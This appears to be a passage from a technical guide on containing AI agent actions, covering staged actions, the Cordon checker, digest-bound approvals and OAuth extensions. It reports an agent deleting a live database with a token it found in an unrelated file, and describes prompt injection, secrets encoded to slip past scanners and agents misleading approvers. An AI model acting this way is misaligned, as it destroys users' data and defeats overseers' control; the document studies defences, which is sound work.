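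The shop therefore needs some limits that don't depend on the estimates. It could cap the agent's total refunds per day and require a person's approval above the cap, which would limit the damage from many small errors. It could also withhold from the agent any credential that can delete the live database, so that a wrong estimate of p can't lead the agent to delete it.

### Checking afterwards instead

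Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argue that people should often check an agent's work after it has acted, because people find a result easier to judge than the code or command that would produce it. To make this safe, they rely on undoing actions where possible and limiting the damage from those that can't be undone.

GoEX, a program that carries out agents' actions, follows this plan. When an agent calls an outside service, GoEX looks in a table for a call that reverses the action. If the table has none, GoEX has the language model write one and records whether it worked. For a database, the owner can have GoEX keep the transaction open until a person accepts the result, or commit the change and rely on a command that reverses it. If the model wrote that command, GoEX first tests it on a small mock database. When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX restricts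 access, so an agent might be able to read messages but not send them.

Patil and colleagues say their approach to model-written reversals allows the model "to be wrong at most once". That risk is acceptable for a chat message but too great for the only copy of a database. For cases that need a guarantee, they suggest that developers fill in the table of reversals themselves and limit the agent to calls with a known reversal. They support their approach with argument and a working design, but don't measure how often the reversals succeed. They also accept that for some work, such as an audit report, it may be better to check the process than the result.

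Some evidence suggests that experienced users move in this direction by themselves. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its evidence comes overwhelmingly from software development, where people can test a result before releasing it. Users may also be too slow to interrupt some actions, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

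The shop can undo an action after a later check only if the check happens before the reversal window closes. A daily review of deletions falls well within Railway's 48 hours, so the agent could delete test volumes without asking. A daily review of small refunds would probably come too late to cancel most of them, but it could reveal that the agent had misread a policy before it repeated the mistake with another 100 customers.

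## Hold actions back until the whole task has been checked

An approver who sees one call at a time can miss a mistake that only appears when several calls are read together. A reviewer who checks after the task can see all the calls, but by then any emails have already been sent. Staging, where it is possible, avoids both problems. As the agent works through its task, software prepares each consequential action but holds it back so that it has no outside effect. A person or a program then checks all the actions together before releasing any of them.

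### Ways to hold an action

Most of these methods are older than language-model agents. They differ in what they hold and in who can still stop it.

| Method | What waits | Who can still cancel | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The real request, which the shop has not yet sent | The shop, by never sending it | Two requests for every action, and a preview that can go out of date |
| Shadow copy | Changes to files or data | Whoever runs the copy, by discarding it | Time and storage for copying |
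| Outbox | Outgoing messages | The shop, until a relay sends them | A relay to run, and occasional duplicates |
| Delayed sending | A message, until a set time | The sender, until that time | Every message arrives late |
| Soft deletion | Permanent removal of data | Anyone the provider allows to restore it | Storage, and the loss of the data's use in the meantime |
| Two-phase commit | Prepared changes in several systems | Each system until it has prepared, then only the coordinator | Locked records, extra messages and a risk of getting stuck |

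In a dry run, the receiving system works out what a request would do without doing it. Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, handles a dry run almost like a real request. According to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019), the server fills in missing settings, checks the request against its rules and returns the result, but does not store it. However, some plug-ins change things while they check a request. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design document for the feature, describes one that adjusts the available quota as soon as it receives a request. Kubernetes therefore refuses a dry run unless every plug-in of the kind that customers add is declared to have no side effects. An agent's owner can't add dry runs from outside, because they depend on the inner workings of the provider's system.

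Railway's dashboard has a related feature called staged changes. A customer can add a service or remove a database, then review the changes and discard any of them. Abdelwahab writes that nothing takes effect until the customer deploys. The PocketOS agent's request went straight to the API and skipped this step.

A shadow copy lets the agent see the results of its changes without altering the original. It can use few resources if the software stores only the differences. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a checker that applies a proposed action to such a copy of a graph modeling the agent's surroundings, then tests the result against rules. The work grows with the number of changes, not the size of the graph. If the graph lacks a fact that a rule needs, the checker returns "indeterminate" instead of a pass or a failure.

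Copying a working computer takes longer. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. The copy also has to be complete. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that many tools restore an agent's files but not the memory of its running programs, so the two no longer match. Nor does a local copy cover anything outside the computer. If the agent has rented a cloud server, restoring the agent's files leaves the server running.

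Even without an agent, the shop needs to both mark the order as refunded and email the customer. If it sends the email first, the database change may fail, and if it saves the change first, the program may crash before sending the email. Richardson (2025), in *Pattern: Transactional outbox*, recommends storing the message in an outbox in the same database transaction as the change, so that either both are saved or neither is. A separate program, the relay, then sends the messages in the outbox. For staging, the relay must send only the messages that have passed the check.

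The relay can crash after sending a message but before recording that it did, and it will then send the message again. A receiving program can ignore the duplicate by recording message IDs, but a customer will get two emails. The outside world also catches up with the database only after a delay, as morling.dev's *revisiting the outbox pattern* notes, so for a while the order is marked "refunded" but the customer hasn't been told.

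Delayed sending is simpler, but a delayed email goes out if nobody looks at it, whereas an email in a checked outbox stays there. A delay is good enough for low-risk messages such as shipping notices.

Soft deletion delays less of an action than the other methods do. Railway's 48-hour hold, for example, delays only the permanent removal of a volume, and the shop's software still loses access to it immediately. The hold also has to cover the backups, and Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays their deletion too.

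### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit lets several systems make a change together or not at all. Suppose the shop keeps its orders in one database and its accounts in another, and both must record the refund. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes the procedure, which relies on a program called the coordinator.

1. Each database makes its part of the change provisionally. At this stage either one can still refuse, which cancels the change for both.
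2. The orders database saves its part to disk and reports to the coordinator that it is prepared. It can no longer withdraw on its own.
3. The coordinator asks the accounts database to prepare, and that database saves its part and reports back.
4. The coordinator records the decision to commit and sends it to both. If one of them has not reported in time, the coordinator tells both to abort instead.

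With N databases, this takes 3N − 1 messages. The first database to prepare sends one message, the other N − 1 each receive a request and send a reply, and all N receive a copy of the decision. The shop's two databases need five messages.

A coordinator failure after both databases have prepared is a bigger problem than the number of messages. Neither database can determine whether the decision was to commit or to abort, so both have to wait until someone repairs the coordinator. According to the *PREPARE TRANSACTION* page of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a prepared transaction survives a crash but keeps its locks, so other programs can't alter the same records. In extreme cases, a forgotten prepared transaction can force the whole database to shut down. An administrator can commit it or roll it back by hand, but a wrong guess would leave the two databases inconsistent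 with each other. Gray and Lamport propose using 2F + 1 coordinators, which can still reach a decision if F of them fail, so a system with three coordinators can tolerate one failure.

Two-phase commit requires every participant to support the "prepare" step. The shop can arrange that for its own databases, but ordinary web APIs and mail servers don't support it, according to *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes another system for holding agents' actions. The shop therefore can't use two-phase commit to ensure that a Stripe refund and an email either both go through or both don't.

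### How Cordon checks a task as a whole

Cordon, built by Chen and colleagues, combines a shadow copy with an outbox and treats the agent's whole task as one transaction. The later *Agentic Transaction* (2026) also treats the task as the unit that either commits or gets undone.

Chen and colleagues use the example of an agent that investigates an outage. It reads the application's logs, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a message for the on-call team's Slack channel. Each step is normal, but the logs contain an API key, so the message could disclose the key to everyone in the channel.

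**Prepare.** Cordon intercepts each tool call after the agent has filled in the details but before the call runs. It writes the note to a shadow copy of the workspace, where only the agent can read it. It puts the Slack message in an outbox with its destination and an ID that helps prevent duplicate sending. Cordon also labels each result and records which earlier results it came from. Here, it records that the summary came from the log and the message came from the summary.

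**Validate.** Cordon then checks the whole task against its rules. One rule forbids any unauthorised path from a result that contains a secret to an outside destination, and the Slack message breaks it. A scanner that searches outgoing text for the key could miss it if the agent had encoded or reworded it, but the message would still break this rule because its path would be the same. A summary that leaves the key out also breaks the rule, so someone has to decide whether to let it through. Their approval covers only that action and destination, for a limited time.

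**Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon saves a list of everything it is about to change or send, moves the note into the real workspace and releases the message. If the task fails, Cordon discards the note and cancels the message, so the key never reaches Slack.

Cordon also uses the saved records to decide how to handle each task after a crash. It abandons a task that was prepared but shows no sign of having run, and asks a person to review one that ran partway. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

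All this applies only to calls that pass through Cordon. By default, it blocks network access for terminal commands, which would probably have stopped the PocketOS agent's curl request. But the request might have gone through if the owner had put Railway on the list of allowed hosts.

### What the tests of Cordon measured

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led an agent towards a harmful result, such as sending out a disguised secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the harm occurred in all 45 tasks, and Cordon prevented it in every one. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as output filters and checks on individual tools, prevented the harm in 14 tasks, missed it in 26 and detected it in five only after it had happened.

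The design of the comparison favours Cordon. The researchers built the tasks themselves, by crossing nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk that a view of the whole task should reveal. They also wrote the stand-ins, which imitate each defence's strategy but are not the commercial products. The result is good evidence that checks on single steps miss harms spread over several steps. The shop can't learn from it how common such harms are, or how a well-configured commercial product would have done. Every test used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in the same commercial agent program, and the paper reports no tests against attackers who knew Cordon's rules and tried to get around them.

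All 45 tasks were harmful, so a perfect score also doesn't measure how often Cordon would block legitimate work. Results from two public benchmarks of ordinary tasks give some reassurance. On part of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On part of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the agent scored 100% both with and without Cordon.

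In 15 trials, Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to undo a failed step. It left no differences behind, and the agent could continue its task every time. The fastest alternative, a restore command in the version-control program Git, took 10.99 milliseconds and typically left 73 differences. But Cordon does much of the work earlier, when it prepares the changes. It took 179 milliseconds to go through the whole sequence of failing, undoing and checking that work could resume, compared with 100 to 111 for the Git methods.

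The results for running time on the 45 harmful tasks depend on whether the wait for approval counts. This table includes it.

| How approvers responded | Average task time | Change | Tokens used in all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 seconds | | 1.89 million |
| Approved every request | 31.35 seconds | +22.7% | 1.36 million |
| Rejected risky requests | 23.64 seconds | −7.5% | 1.42 million |
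| Mixed | 31.12 seconds | +21.8% | 1.45 million |

Tasks were 24.6% to 27.9% faster with Cordon, not counting the approval wait, and used 23.6% to 28.4% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Cordon's own work took 22% to 24% of the running time, also not counting the approval wait. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to Cordon ending harmful runs early. An honest refund involves no harmful run, so the shop should expect the overhead of the checks without most of the savings.

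### When the agent needs a real answer

Some tasks can't continue while an action is on hold. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent repairing a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run programs together. The agent has to apply a change and see how the cluster responds before it can choose the next step. Nobody can make a useful copy of a cluster that is serving customers, and a dry run shows only whether the cluster would accept the change, not whether the change would fix the fault.

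The shop has a smaller version of this problem. If its email quotes Stripe's reference number for the refund, the agent can't finish the email while the refund is on hold, because the number doesn't exist yet. The agent then leaves the number blank, invents one, or stops and waits. An agent may also treat the held action as done. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that records "order placed" before the database has confirmed the order. If the order then fails, the agent keeps planning as if it had gone through.

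A clear reply from the tool helps with the last problem. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the tool replies that the action requires confirmation and gives the agent an ID for it. The agent can then work on something else until it is notified that someone has approved or rejected the action.

Mohammadi and colleagues avoid much of the problem by holding back only actions that cannot be undone. In their example, a travel agent program books a flight and a hotel immediately and receives real confirmations, because it can cancel both later. Only the email to the traveller waits, and the program receives a "queued" status for it. In tests with a real mail server, the system delivered 500 valid emails and held back all 500 that belonged to tasks that later failed or were cancelled. When the researchers mislabelled the emails, 300 of 500 went out. Labelling the tools correctly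 therefore matters as much as the software that holds the actions.

The owner should decide in advance which actions run first and which wait. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that work for different owners, requires each session to choose whether to make changes and then report them or to wait for a coordinator's permission. *MPAC* rejects software that switches between the two without notice because such switching is hard to audit.

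### When a held action goes stale

Suppose the agent finds at 10:00 that a storage volume is unused and prepares to delete it. At 11:00 a colleague connects the volume to a new service, and at noon a manager approves the deletion. Railway would accept the request without an error, and the first sign of trouble would be the new service failing.

Lyu and colleagues recorded a similar failure in a live cluster. One agent listed the services running a faulty version of a program so that it could repair them. Before it made the repairs, another agent copied one of those services for a trial release. The copy was not on the first agent's list, so it kept the faulty version, but both agents reported success.

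A hash of the data doesn't always reveal that something has changed. In an example from He and Yu, an agent relies on a certificate when it orders from a supplier, but the issuer revokes the certificate before the order goes through. The hash still matches because the certificate file hasn't changed.

The simplest protection is to check the conditions again just before releasing an action. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends tying each approval to a target, a change and the conditions under which it holds, and rechecking all of them before the action runs. The shop's software would check with Railway again whether anything is connected to the volume before deleting it. The conditions could still change in the short time between the check and the deletion.

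He and Yu close that gap by keeping the inputs fixed until the commit is complete. Their prototype prevented every error they introduced on purpose and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to a commit. The method works only if every system that provides an input supports it, which the shop can arrange for its own database but probably not for outside services.

Keeping the inputs fixed for the whole task, and not just for the commit, causes long delays because agents are slow. Lyu and colleagues compared methods on ten sets of tasks in which agents needed the same data. When each agent locked the data it used until it finished, the agents often blocked one another and were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another. When agents worked without locks and restarted after a conflict, they ran at 0.93 times the speed of agents working in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens.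 The researchers' method, which tells an agent what has changed and lets it repair only the affected steps, was 1.4 times as fast as working in turn. However, it relies on the model's judgement, and an inexpensive model misjudged whether a change mattered in 5% of trials.

### When a released batch fails halfway

Even a batch that passes every check goes out one action at a time, so Stripe may accept the refund and the email provider may then reject the message. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit and argue that software built on top of the tools can't rule it out unless the tools support something like two-phase commit. Their system retries a limited number of times, then stops and gives the operator a record of which actions went out and which failed. Without that record, the shop might not learn of the failure until the customer asked about her money.

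The shop can at least choose the order, and it should send the email only after Stripe has accepted the refund. The agent can then include the reference number, and if the email fails, it can send another. If the email went first and the refund failed, the shop would have promised the customer 480 euros that were not on their way. Deleting the volume has nothing to do with this customer, so the shop should check and release that action separately.

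## Bind the approval to the exact action

Before the shop's software releases a refund, it must check that the outgoing request is the one the manager approved. A login or an ordinary access token isn't enough, because neither contains the amount. The software can do much of this check by comparing a digest of the approved details with a digest of the request. But the comparison is only useful if the manager saw the real details, read them, and would still approve them when the money moves.

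### What a valid token establishes

The refund request includes a credential, which Stripe checks to confirm that the request comes from the shop's account. If a provider uses OAuth, the program receives an access token limited to one or more scopes, such as permission to read payments or issue refunds.

Suppose the customer paid 5,000 euros for several items and has returned one worth 480. The manager approves a 480-euro refund. The agent then adds a zero by mistake, or follows an instruction an attacker hid in a customer's message, and requests 4,800. The request goes through because the credential is genuine and permits refunds, and the original payment is large enough to cover the amount. The agent could also name another customer's payment and send the right amount to the wrong person.

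### OAuth extensions that narrow the gap

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has published extensions that make tokens more specific or harder to misuse. One of them, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), lets a program describe one action in detail instead of asking for a broad scope. In its example, the program asks to transfer 123.50 euros to "Merchant A" at a particular account number. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, shows these details to the account's owner and asks for consent. It then makes the details available to the API that moves the money, and the API enforces them. If the shop's token covered only 480 euros on one payment, a request for 4,800 would fail.

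This has been a published standard (RFC 9396) since 2023, but it works only where an API supports it. Each API defines its own fields, and there is no standard way to compare two descriptions. There is also no standard way for a program to find out which fields an API expects, though *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one. The token in the standard's example lasts an hour, so unless the API tracks how often a token is used, a program could use such a token for two refunds of 480 euros.

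Another 2023 standard, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449), protects against stolen tokens. The program holds a private key and signs a proof for each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This might have stopped the PocketOS agent, which found its token in an unrelated file, as long as the key was out of its reach. But the proof covers only the request's web address and method, not the body, where the amount usually is. If the refund agent's own software holds the key, it can also sign a valid proof for a 4,800-euro refund.

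With step-up authentication (RFC 9470), an API can refuse a request until the user logs in again. In a late draft of that standard, IETF's *OAuth Authn Challenge* (2023), the API's reply specifies how strong or recent the login must be, and the program sends the user to the authorisation server to meet that requirement. A fresh fingerprint check is good evidence that the manager was present a minute ago, but it is not evidence that they saw the figure of 480 euros.

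Backchannel approval (CIBA), which the OpenID Foundation finalised in 2021, sends the approval request to another device. The shop's program asks the authorisation server to contact the manager, who approves on a phone while the program waits for its token. The program can add a short message that appears on both devices to help the manager match the prompt to the request. The message is only text, but Lodderstedt and colleagues also allow programs to send the structured description through CIBA, so that the token covers the amount.

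Inside the shop, one refund may pass through an order service, a fraud check and a payment service. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a signed token that travels with the request through all three and lasts minutes at most. The token can include the original amount, so the payment service can detect if the order service has changed 480 to 4,800. However, a central service issues the token, and no approver signs it. It is also valid only among systems under the same security controls, so it doesn't protect the request after it leaves for Stripe. The OAuth working group had reached consensus on the draft by August 2026, but the IETF had not yet made it a standard.

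A newer proposal, *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), relies on the API to describe the action. The API answers a risky request with a refusal and a signed description of the operation. The agent must pass this description unchanged to the authorisation server, which checks it, obtains any approval it needs and issues a token for that operation. The agent then sends its request again with the new token. In the draft's example of a 5,000-pound payment, the description expires after five minutes.

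The API itself makes this check, so an agent can't avoid it by calling the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did, and the shop can't add it without the provider's help. The draft is still changing. The May version of Rosomakho (2026) had the authorisation server issue a transaction token, which the June version replaced with an ordinary access token.

### Two precedents from payments

For decades, chip card payments have included a code that depends on the amount. The shop's terminal sends the chip the amount, the currency, the date and a random number. The chip combines these with its own transaction counter and uses a secret key to compute the code, called a cryptogram in the EMV standard for chip cards. The bank that issued the card can derive the same key, so it repeats the calculation and declines the payment if the results differ, as they would if someone changed 48 euros to 480 on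 the way to the bank.

The cryptogram has gaps that matter for agents too. EMV's minimum set of inputs doesn't include the merchant's identity, so the cryptogram is tied to an amount but not necessarily to a payee. The card also has no screen, so the customer has to trust the terminal to display the same amount it passes to the chip. The bank can compute the cryptogram too, which makes it weaker evidence in a dispute than a signature that only the customer's device could have made.

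Since 2019, an EU regulation has required banks to show customers the amount and the payee when they make an online payment that requires strong authentication. The approval code must be specific to both, and changing either one makes the code invalid. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the named payees. The rule protects people who pay from their own accounts. A card refund that a shop orders through an API doesn't normally involve such a code, so the shop has to build its own version.

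### Working the digest check

The shop's version needs a gate, a component that checks an action just before it can take effect and releases or refuses it. The check has five steps.

1. The shop's software writes the refund as a record. It includes the operation, the payment, the amount, the currency and the agent that asked.
2. It serialises the record, which means turning it into a single string of characters, and computes the digest.
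3. The manager's phone displays the record, computes the digest for itself and signs it.
4. Just before release, the gate builds a record from the request that is about to leave and computes its digest.
5. If this digest differs from the one the manager signed, the gate refuses the request.

Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256, which takes too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy version. The total starts at zero. For each character of the amount, in order, the function multiplies the total by 31, adds the character's standard code number (52 for "4", 56 for "8", 48 for "0" and 46 for a full stop) and keeps only the last four digits.

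| Amount as written | Toy digest |
|---|---|
| 480 | 1756 |
| 4800 | 4484 |
| 480.00 | 8738 |

The manager signed the digest 1756. The agent then changed the amount to 4800, so the gate computes 4484 and refuses because the digests don't match. The toy digest has only 10,000 possible values, and an attacker could soon find another amount that gives 1756. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so that search is infeasible.

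The last row shows why both sides must serialise the details identically. The amounts 480 and 480.00 are equal, but their digests differ, so the gate would refuse a correct refund. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme to prevent this. The scheme is a published set of rules that fixes details such as field order and spacing. It doesn't alter text inside a field, so if the shop stores amounts as text, it also has to choose between "480" and "480.00".

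Differences in how programs read a record can be dangerous. If a record contains the field "amount" twice, first as 480.00 and then as 4800.00, some programs keep the first value and others keep the last. The manager's phone could then display 480 euros while the payment software sends 4,800, even though both computed the digest from the same characters. Schrock requires software to reject records with duplicate fields, very large numbers, or very deep nesting.

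The gate also has to compute its digest from the outgoing request. If it uses a copy of the record attached to the approval, the digests will match no matter what the agent sends. Stripe expects amounts in cents, so the request contains 48000 where the manager saw 480.00. The gate needs a fixed rule for converting between the two. When software compares records from two systems, Schrock treats a missing or inexact conversion as indeterminate, a result that must never count as a match.

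### What the person sees and signs

Several proposals build a full confirmation procedure around this kind of check. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) starts with the example of a traveller who discusses business and economy class at length with an agent and then tells it to go ahead. The agent books business class, which the traveller can't afford. Schrock's authorization receipts are for organisations that need a named person to approve a risky action. Kumaresan's *counter-sign* (2026) proposes a similar exchange of signed requests and replies.

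| | CHEQ | Authorization receipts | counter-sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The operation and details such as flight, date and price | A display built from the exact action | The action and a short summary |
| What the signature covers | The details shown | A digest of the action, approver, policy, intended recipient and expiry | The decision and the request it answers |
| Who holds the key | The airline's server and a confirmation server | The approver, usually on a phone or security key | Each approver; with only one, the coordinating service may sign instead |
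| When approval lapses | The sample has no expiry | 15 minutes after issue in the example | After 10 or 15 minutes in the examples |

CHEQ keeps the confirmation away from the language model. When the agent tries to book the flight, the airline's server recognises that the request comes from an agent, finds that its policy requires confirmation and puts the booking on hold. It sends back web addresses for the confirmation and the result. The traveller's app opens the confirmation page, where the traveller logs in. The confirmation server fetches the booking details from the airline, which has signed them, and displays them. If the traveller accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and returns the details to the airline, leaving the agent only to collect the result.

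The traveller holds no key in this design, so the signatures are evidence only that two servers recorded a click. Anyone who controls the confirmation server could fabricate a click. The 2025 text also leaves the signature format "TBD". Rosenberg and colleagues last revised the proposal in October 2025, and it expired in April 2026.

Part of the CHEQ design avoids the problem of a changed amount. A bank can offer agents a tool called "transfer funds" that takes no amount or account number. The agent calls it, and the user then enters both on the bank's own page, so the agent can't get them wrong. The shop could do the same with large refunds by letting the agent open a refund form that the manager fills in, though this would take some of the manager's time.

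In Schrock's design, the approver holds the signing key. The manager's phone keeps it in secure hardware and signs only after a fingerprint or PIN check, much as it does for a passkey login. The signed record names the system that should accept the approval and includes a random value so nobody can reuse the approval at the same gate. Before releasing the action, the gate checks the action's digest, the signature, the expiry time and whether the policy is still the one the manager signed under. It also checks that the policy allows the approver and that the approver is not the agent that made the request.

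The signature can be trusted only if the list that links keys to people can be trusted. If the company that runs the approval service also controls that list, it can register its own key under the manager's name and approve anything. Schrock therefore requires the organisation to sign the list itself, or a second party to confirm each new entry.

The design is strongest if the system that carries out the action, here Stripe, also verifies the approval. Schrock ranks a gate in the shop's own software lower because anyone who controls that software can bypass it. That gate still protects against a mistaken or manipulated agent, as long as the agent has no other route to Stripe. The proposal is unsettled and went through six further versions between early July and mid-August 2026.

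Kumaresan also covers requests that nobody answers. Each request has a time limit and a default outcome, and when the time runs out, the coordinating service signs a record of that default. In one example, nobody responds to a supplier payment request within 600 seconds, so the payment is refused. The shop should accept only refusal as a default, since a default of "approve" would treat a manager's absence as consent. However, the request in this example describes the payment only as "release vendor payout", with no amount or payee, so a signature on that request alone would not show whether the manager had approved 480 euros or 4,800.

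Merchants want similar evidence that a customer approved a shopping agent's purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates. In its first version, from 2025, a customer who is present sees the final basket, with its items and price, and signs it with a key on her device. The merchant also signs the basket, which has an expiry time.

PaymentsJournal reports that a newer version supports purchases made while the customer is absent, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The customer can't sign a digest of a purchase that doesn't exist yet, so she signs instructions in advance, and software has to check each limit separately. A maximum of 100 euros per ticket won't stop an agent from buying ten tickets unless the instructions also limit the number. A standing rule for small refunds needs the same kind of limit.

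Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to keep a tamper-proof record of what the user approved. In April 2026, the two companies contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce*. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO working group developing them. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both as a foundation to evaluate and develop further, so neither is a finished FIDO standard.

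### When the display misleads

A manager can sign the digest of a 4,800-euro refund while the screen shows 480 euros. The signature would be valid, and the gate would detect no mismatch. Schrock calls this the gravest risk in the design and accepts that cryptography can't prove what appeared on a screen.

The first defence is to build the display from the same characters that the software hashes, never from the agent's summary. For valuable actions, Schrock also fixes the screen layout in the signed policy, so nobody can quietly move the amount out of view. Above a threshold the organisation sets, the amount and payee must also appear through a second channel the approval service doesn't control. If the manager's phone shows 480 and a separate message from the payment company shows 4,800, the manager has a chance to notice. The signed record also preserves the true amount, which helps afterwards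 but doesn't stop the refund.

An agent can also mislead approvers through the reason it gives for an action. Schrock lets an agent attach a reason of up to 280 characters, such as "customer was promised this today". An attacker who has manipulated the agent can write that reason too, so the approval screen must show it as plain text without links and label it as the agent's unverified claim.

An approval screen can describe an action accurately and still not help the approver judge it. If the PocketOS agent had needed approval, a screen with the word "delete" and a volume ID would have matched the request exactly, but few people would have recognised the live database from its ID. The approver needs to see the volume's name, the environments that use it and a warning that its backups will be deleted too. The agent shouldn't supply these facts, since it had guessed wrongly about the environment.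 In CHEQ, the airline supplies the price and a description such as "the overnight flight from EWR to MAD", and the servers include both in what they sign. A storage provider could do the same for its volumes.

### Whether approvers read what they sign

Schrock thinks that when human checks fail because there are many requests, it is usually because people approve them without reading, but offers no measurements. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code show that experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each action, but they don't show how many harmful actions people approved when asked.

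A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one refund in 100 is wrong, a manager who catches every mistake will still approve 198 of 200 requests, only two fewer than a manager who reads nothing. Schrock suggests watching how long approvers take and how often they refuse. A manager who approves each request within a second of opening it probably isn't reading it. Slow approval doesn't prove attention either, because the manager may have opened the request and then left the phone on a desk.

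Drills are a better test. With the approvers' general consent, the shop can occasionally show the manager a refund whose amount doesn't match the order, and block it whatever the manager decides. If the manager catches 16 of 20 altered refunds, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 94%. On the earlier figures for the 480-euro refund, asking for approval is worthwhile if the manager catches at least 46% of mistakes, so even the low end of the range would justify it. If the manager catches only five, the shop should change the screen or reduce the number of requests before it relies on approvals.

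These drills show only how well managers catch the mistakes the shop thinks to plant. A manager may be good at spotting an extra zero but still miss a refund to the wrong customer, because the right and wrong payees both appear as long strings of letters and digits. So the shop should test changes to the amount and the payee separately.

### Approvals that outlive the facts

A digest fixes what the manager approved, but the reasons for approving it can change. Suppose the manager approves the refund at 10:00, and at 10:05 a colleague who doesn't know about it sends the customer 480 euros by bank transfer. At 10:10 the agent's request still matches the digest and the approval hasn't expired, so the gate releases the refund and the customer receives the money twice.

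A shorter expiry time reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and it creates more work. If requests expire after 15 minutes, any sent during the first half of a manager's 30-minute meeting will lapse before it ends, and the agent will have to ask again. The extra requests may make the manager less attentive. For a refund that can safely wait, the shop could allow a longer period and check the facts again when it releases the money.

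As with any held action, that check works only if the approval record lists the facts the decision depends on. For the refund, those facts might be that the customer has returned the item and has received nothing for it so far. Even then, the gate would find the bank transfer only if the colleague had recorded it against the order.

The rules can also change while a request is waiting, so Schrock has the manager sign a digest of the policy along with the action. If the shop lowers the limit for refunds with one approver from 500 euros to 300, the policy's digest changes and the gate refuses the old approval. The same design requires the gate to check the approval's expiry against its own clock. If software queues a refund for later, this check should happen when the refund is released, because the approval may expire while the refund is queued.

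## Send the command once and find out whether it ran

The gate has released the refund, and the shop's software sends the request to Stripe, but the connection drops before a reply arrives. The shop can't tell whether the network lost the request or lost only the reply, after Stripe issued the refund. The customer gets 960 euros if the shop resends a request that already ran, and nothing if it doesn't resend one that was lost.

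### What an acknowledgement shows

Even when a response arrives, it may not show that the refund happened, because the request travels over several protocols and each one confirms something different.

Under TCP, the receiving machine acknowledges the data it receives, and the sending machine resends whatever is missing. An acknowledgement shows that the request reached the machine at the other end of the connection, but Stripe's payment software may not have read it yet and could crash before it does. TCP discards duplicates only within a single connection, so if the shop reconnects and sends the refund request again, TCP delivers it as new data.

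TLS protects the channel but doesn't cover what Stripe does with the request after it arrives. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) currently defines the protocol. The IETF published it in July as RFC 9846, a minor revision of TLS 1.3 that replaces RFC 8446.

An HTTP status code is the server's own report of what it did. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard known as RFC 9110, gives three codes for a successful deletion. A server should send 202 if the deletion will probably succeed but hasn't happened yet, and 204 or 200 if it has. A 202 therefore confirms only that the server accepted the request. http.dev's *202 Accepted* notes that the server may never complete the request and can't send a second HTTP response to report the outcome, so the shop has to check for itself.

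A 204 response can also mislead, because a deletion in HTTP removes the link between an address and whatever was there, and the server may keep the underlying data. A storage provider that holds deleted volumes for 48 hours could correctly return a 204 in the first second.

### The two generals problem

The shop could confirm that it received Stripe's reply, and Stripe could confirm that confirmation, but the network can lose any of these messages too. A classic puzzle shows why no number of confirmations solves the problem.

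Two generals are camped on either side of a valley that the enemy holds. They will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only by sending messengers across the valley, where the enemy may capture them. The first general sends a message proposing dawn. He won't attack unless he knows it arrived, so the second general sends a reply. Now the second general doesn't know whether the reply arrived.

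Suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee a joint attack, and take the shortest one that does. The enemy might capture the last messenger. The general who sent that messenger can't know this and will attack either way. Since the exchange always works, the other general must also attack without the last message. But then a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

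The shop has an easier problem than the generals because it doesn't have to act at the same moment as Stripe. If a reply arrives, the shop knows that Stripe issued the refund, and Stripe doesn't need to know that the reply arrived. If no reply arrives, the shop can ask again when the connection returns.

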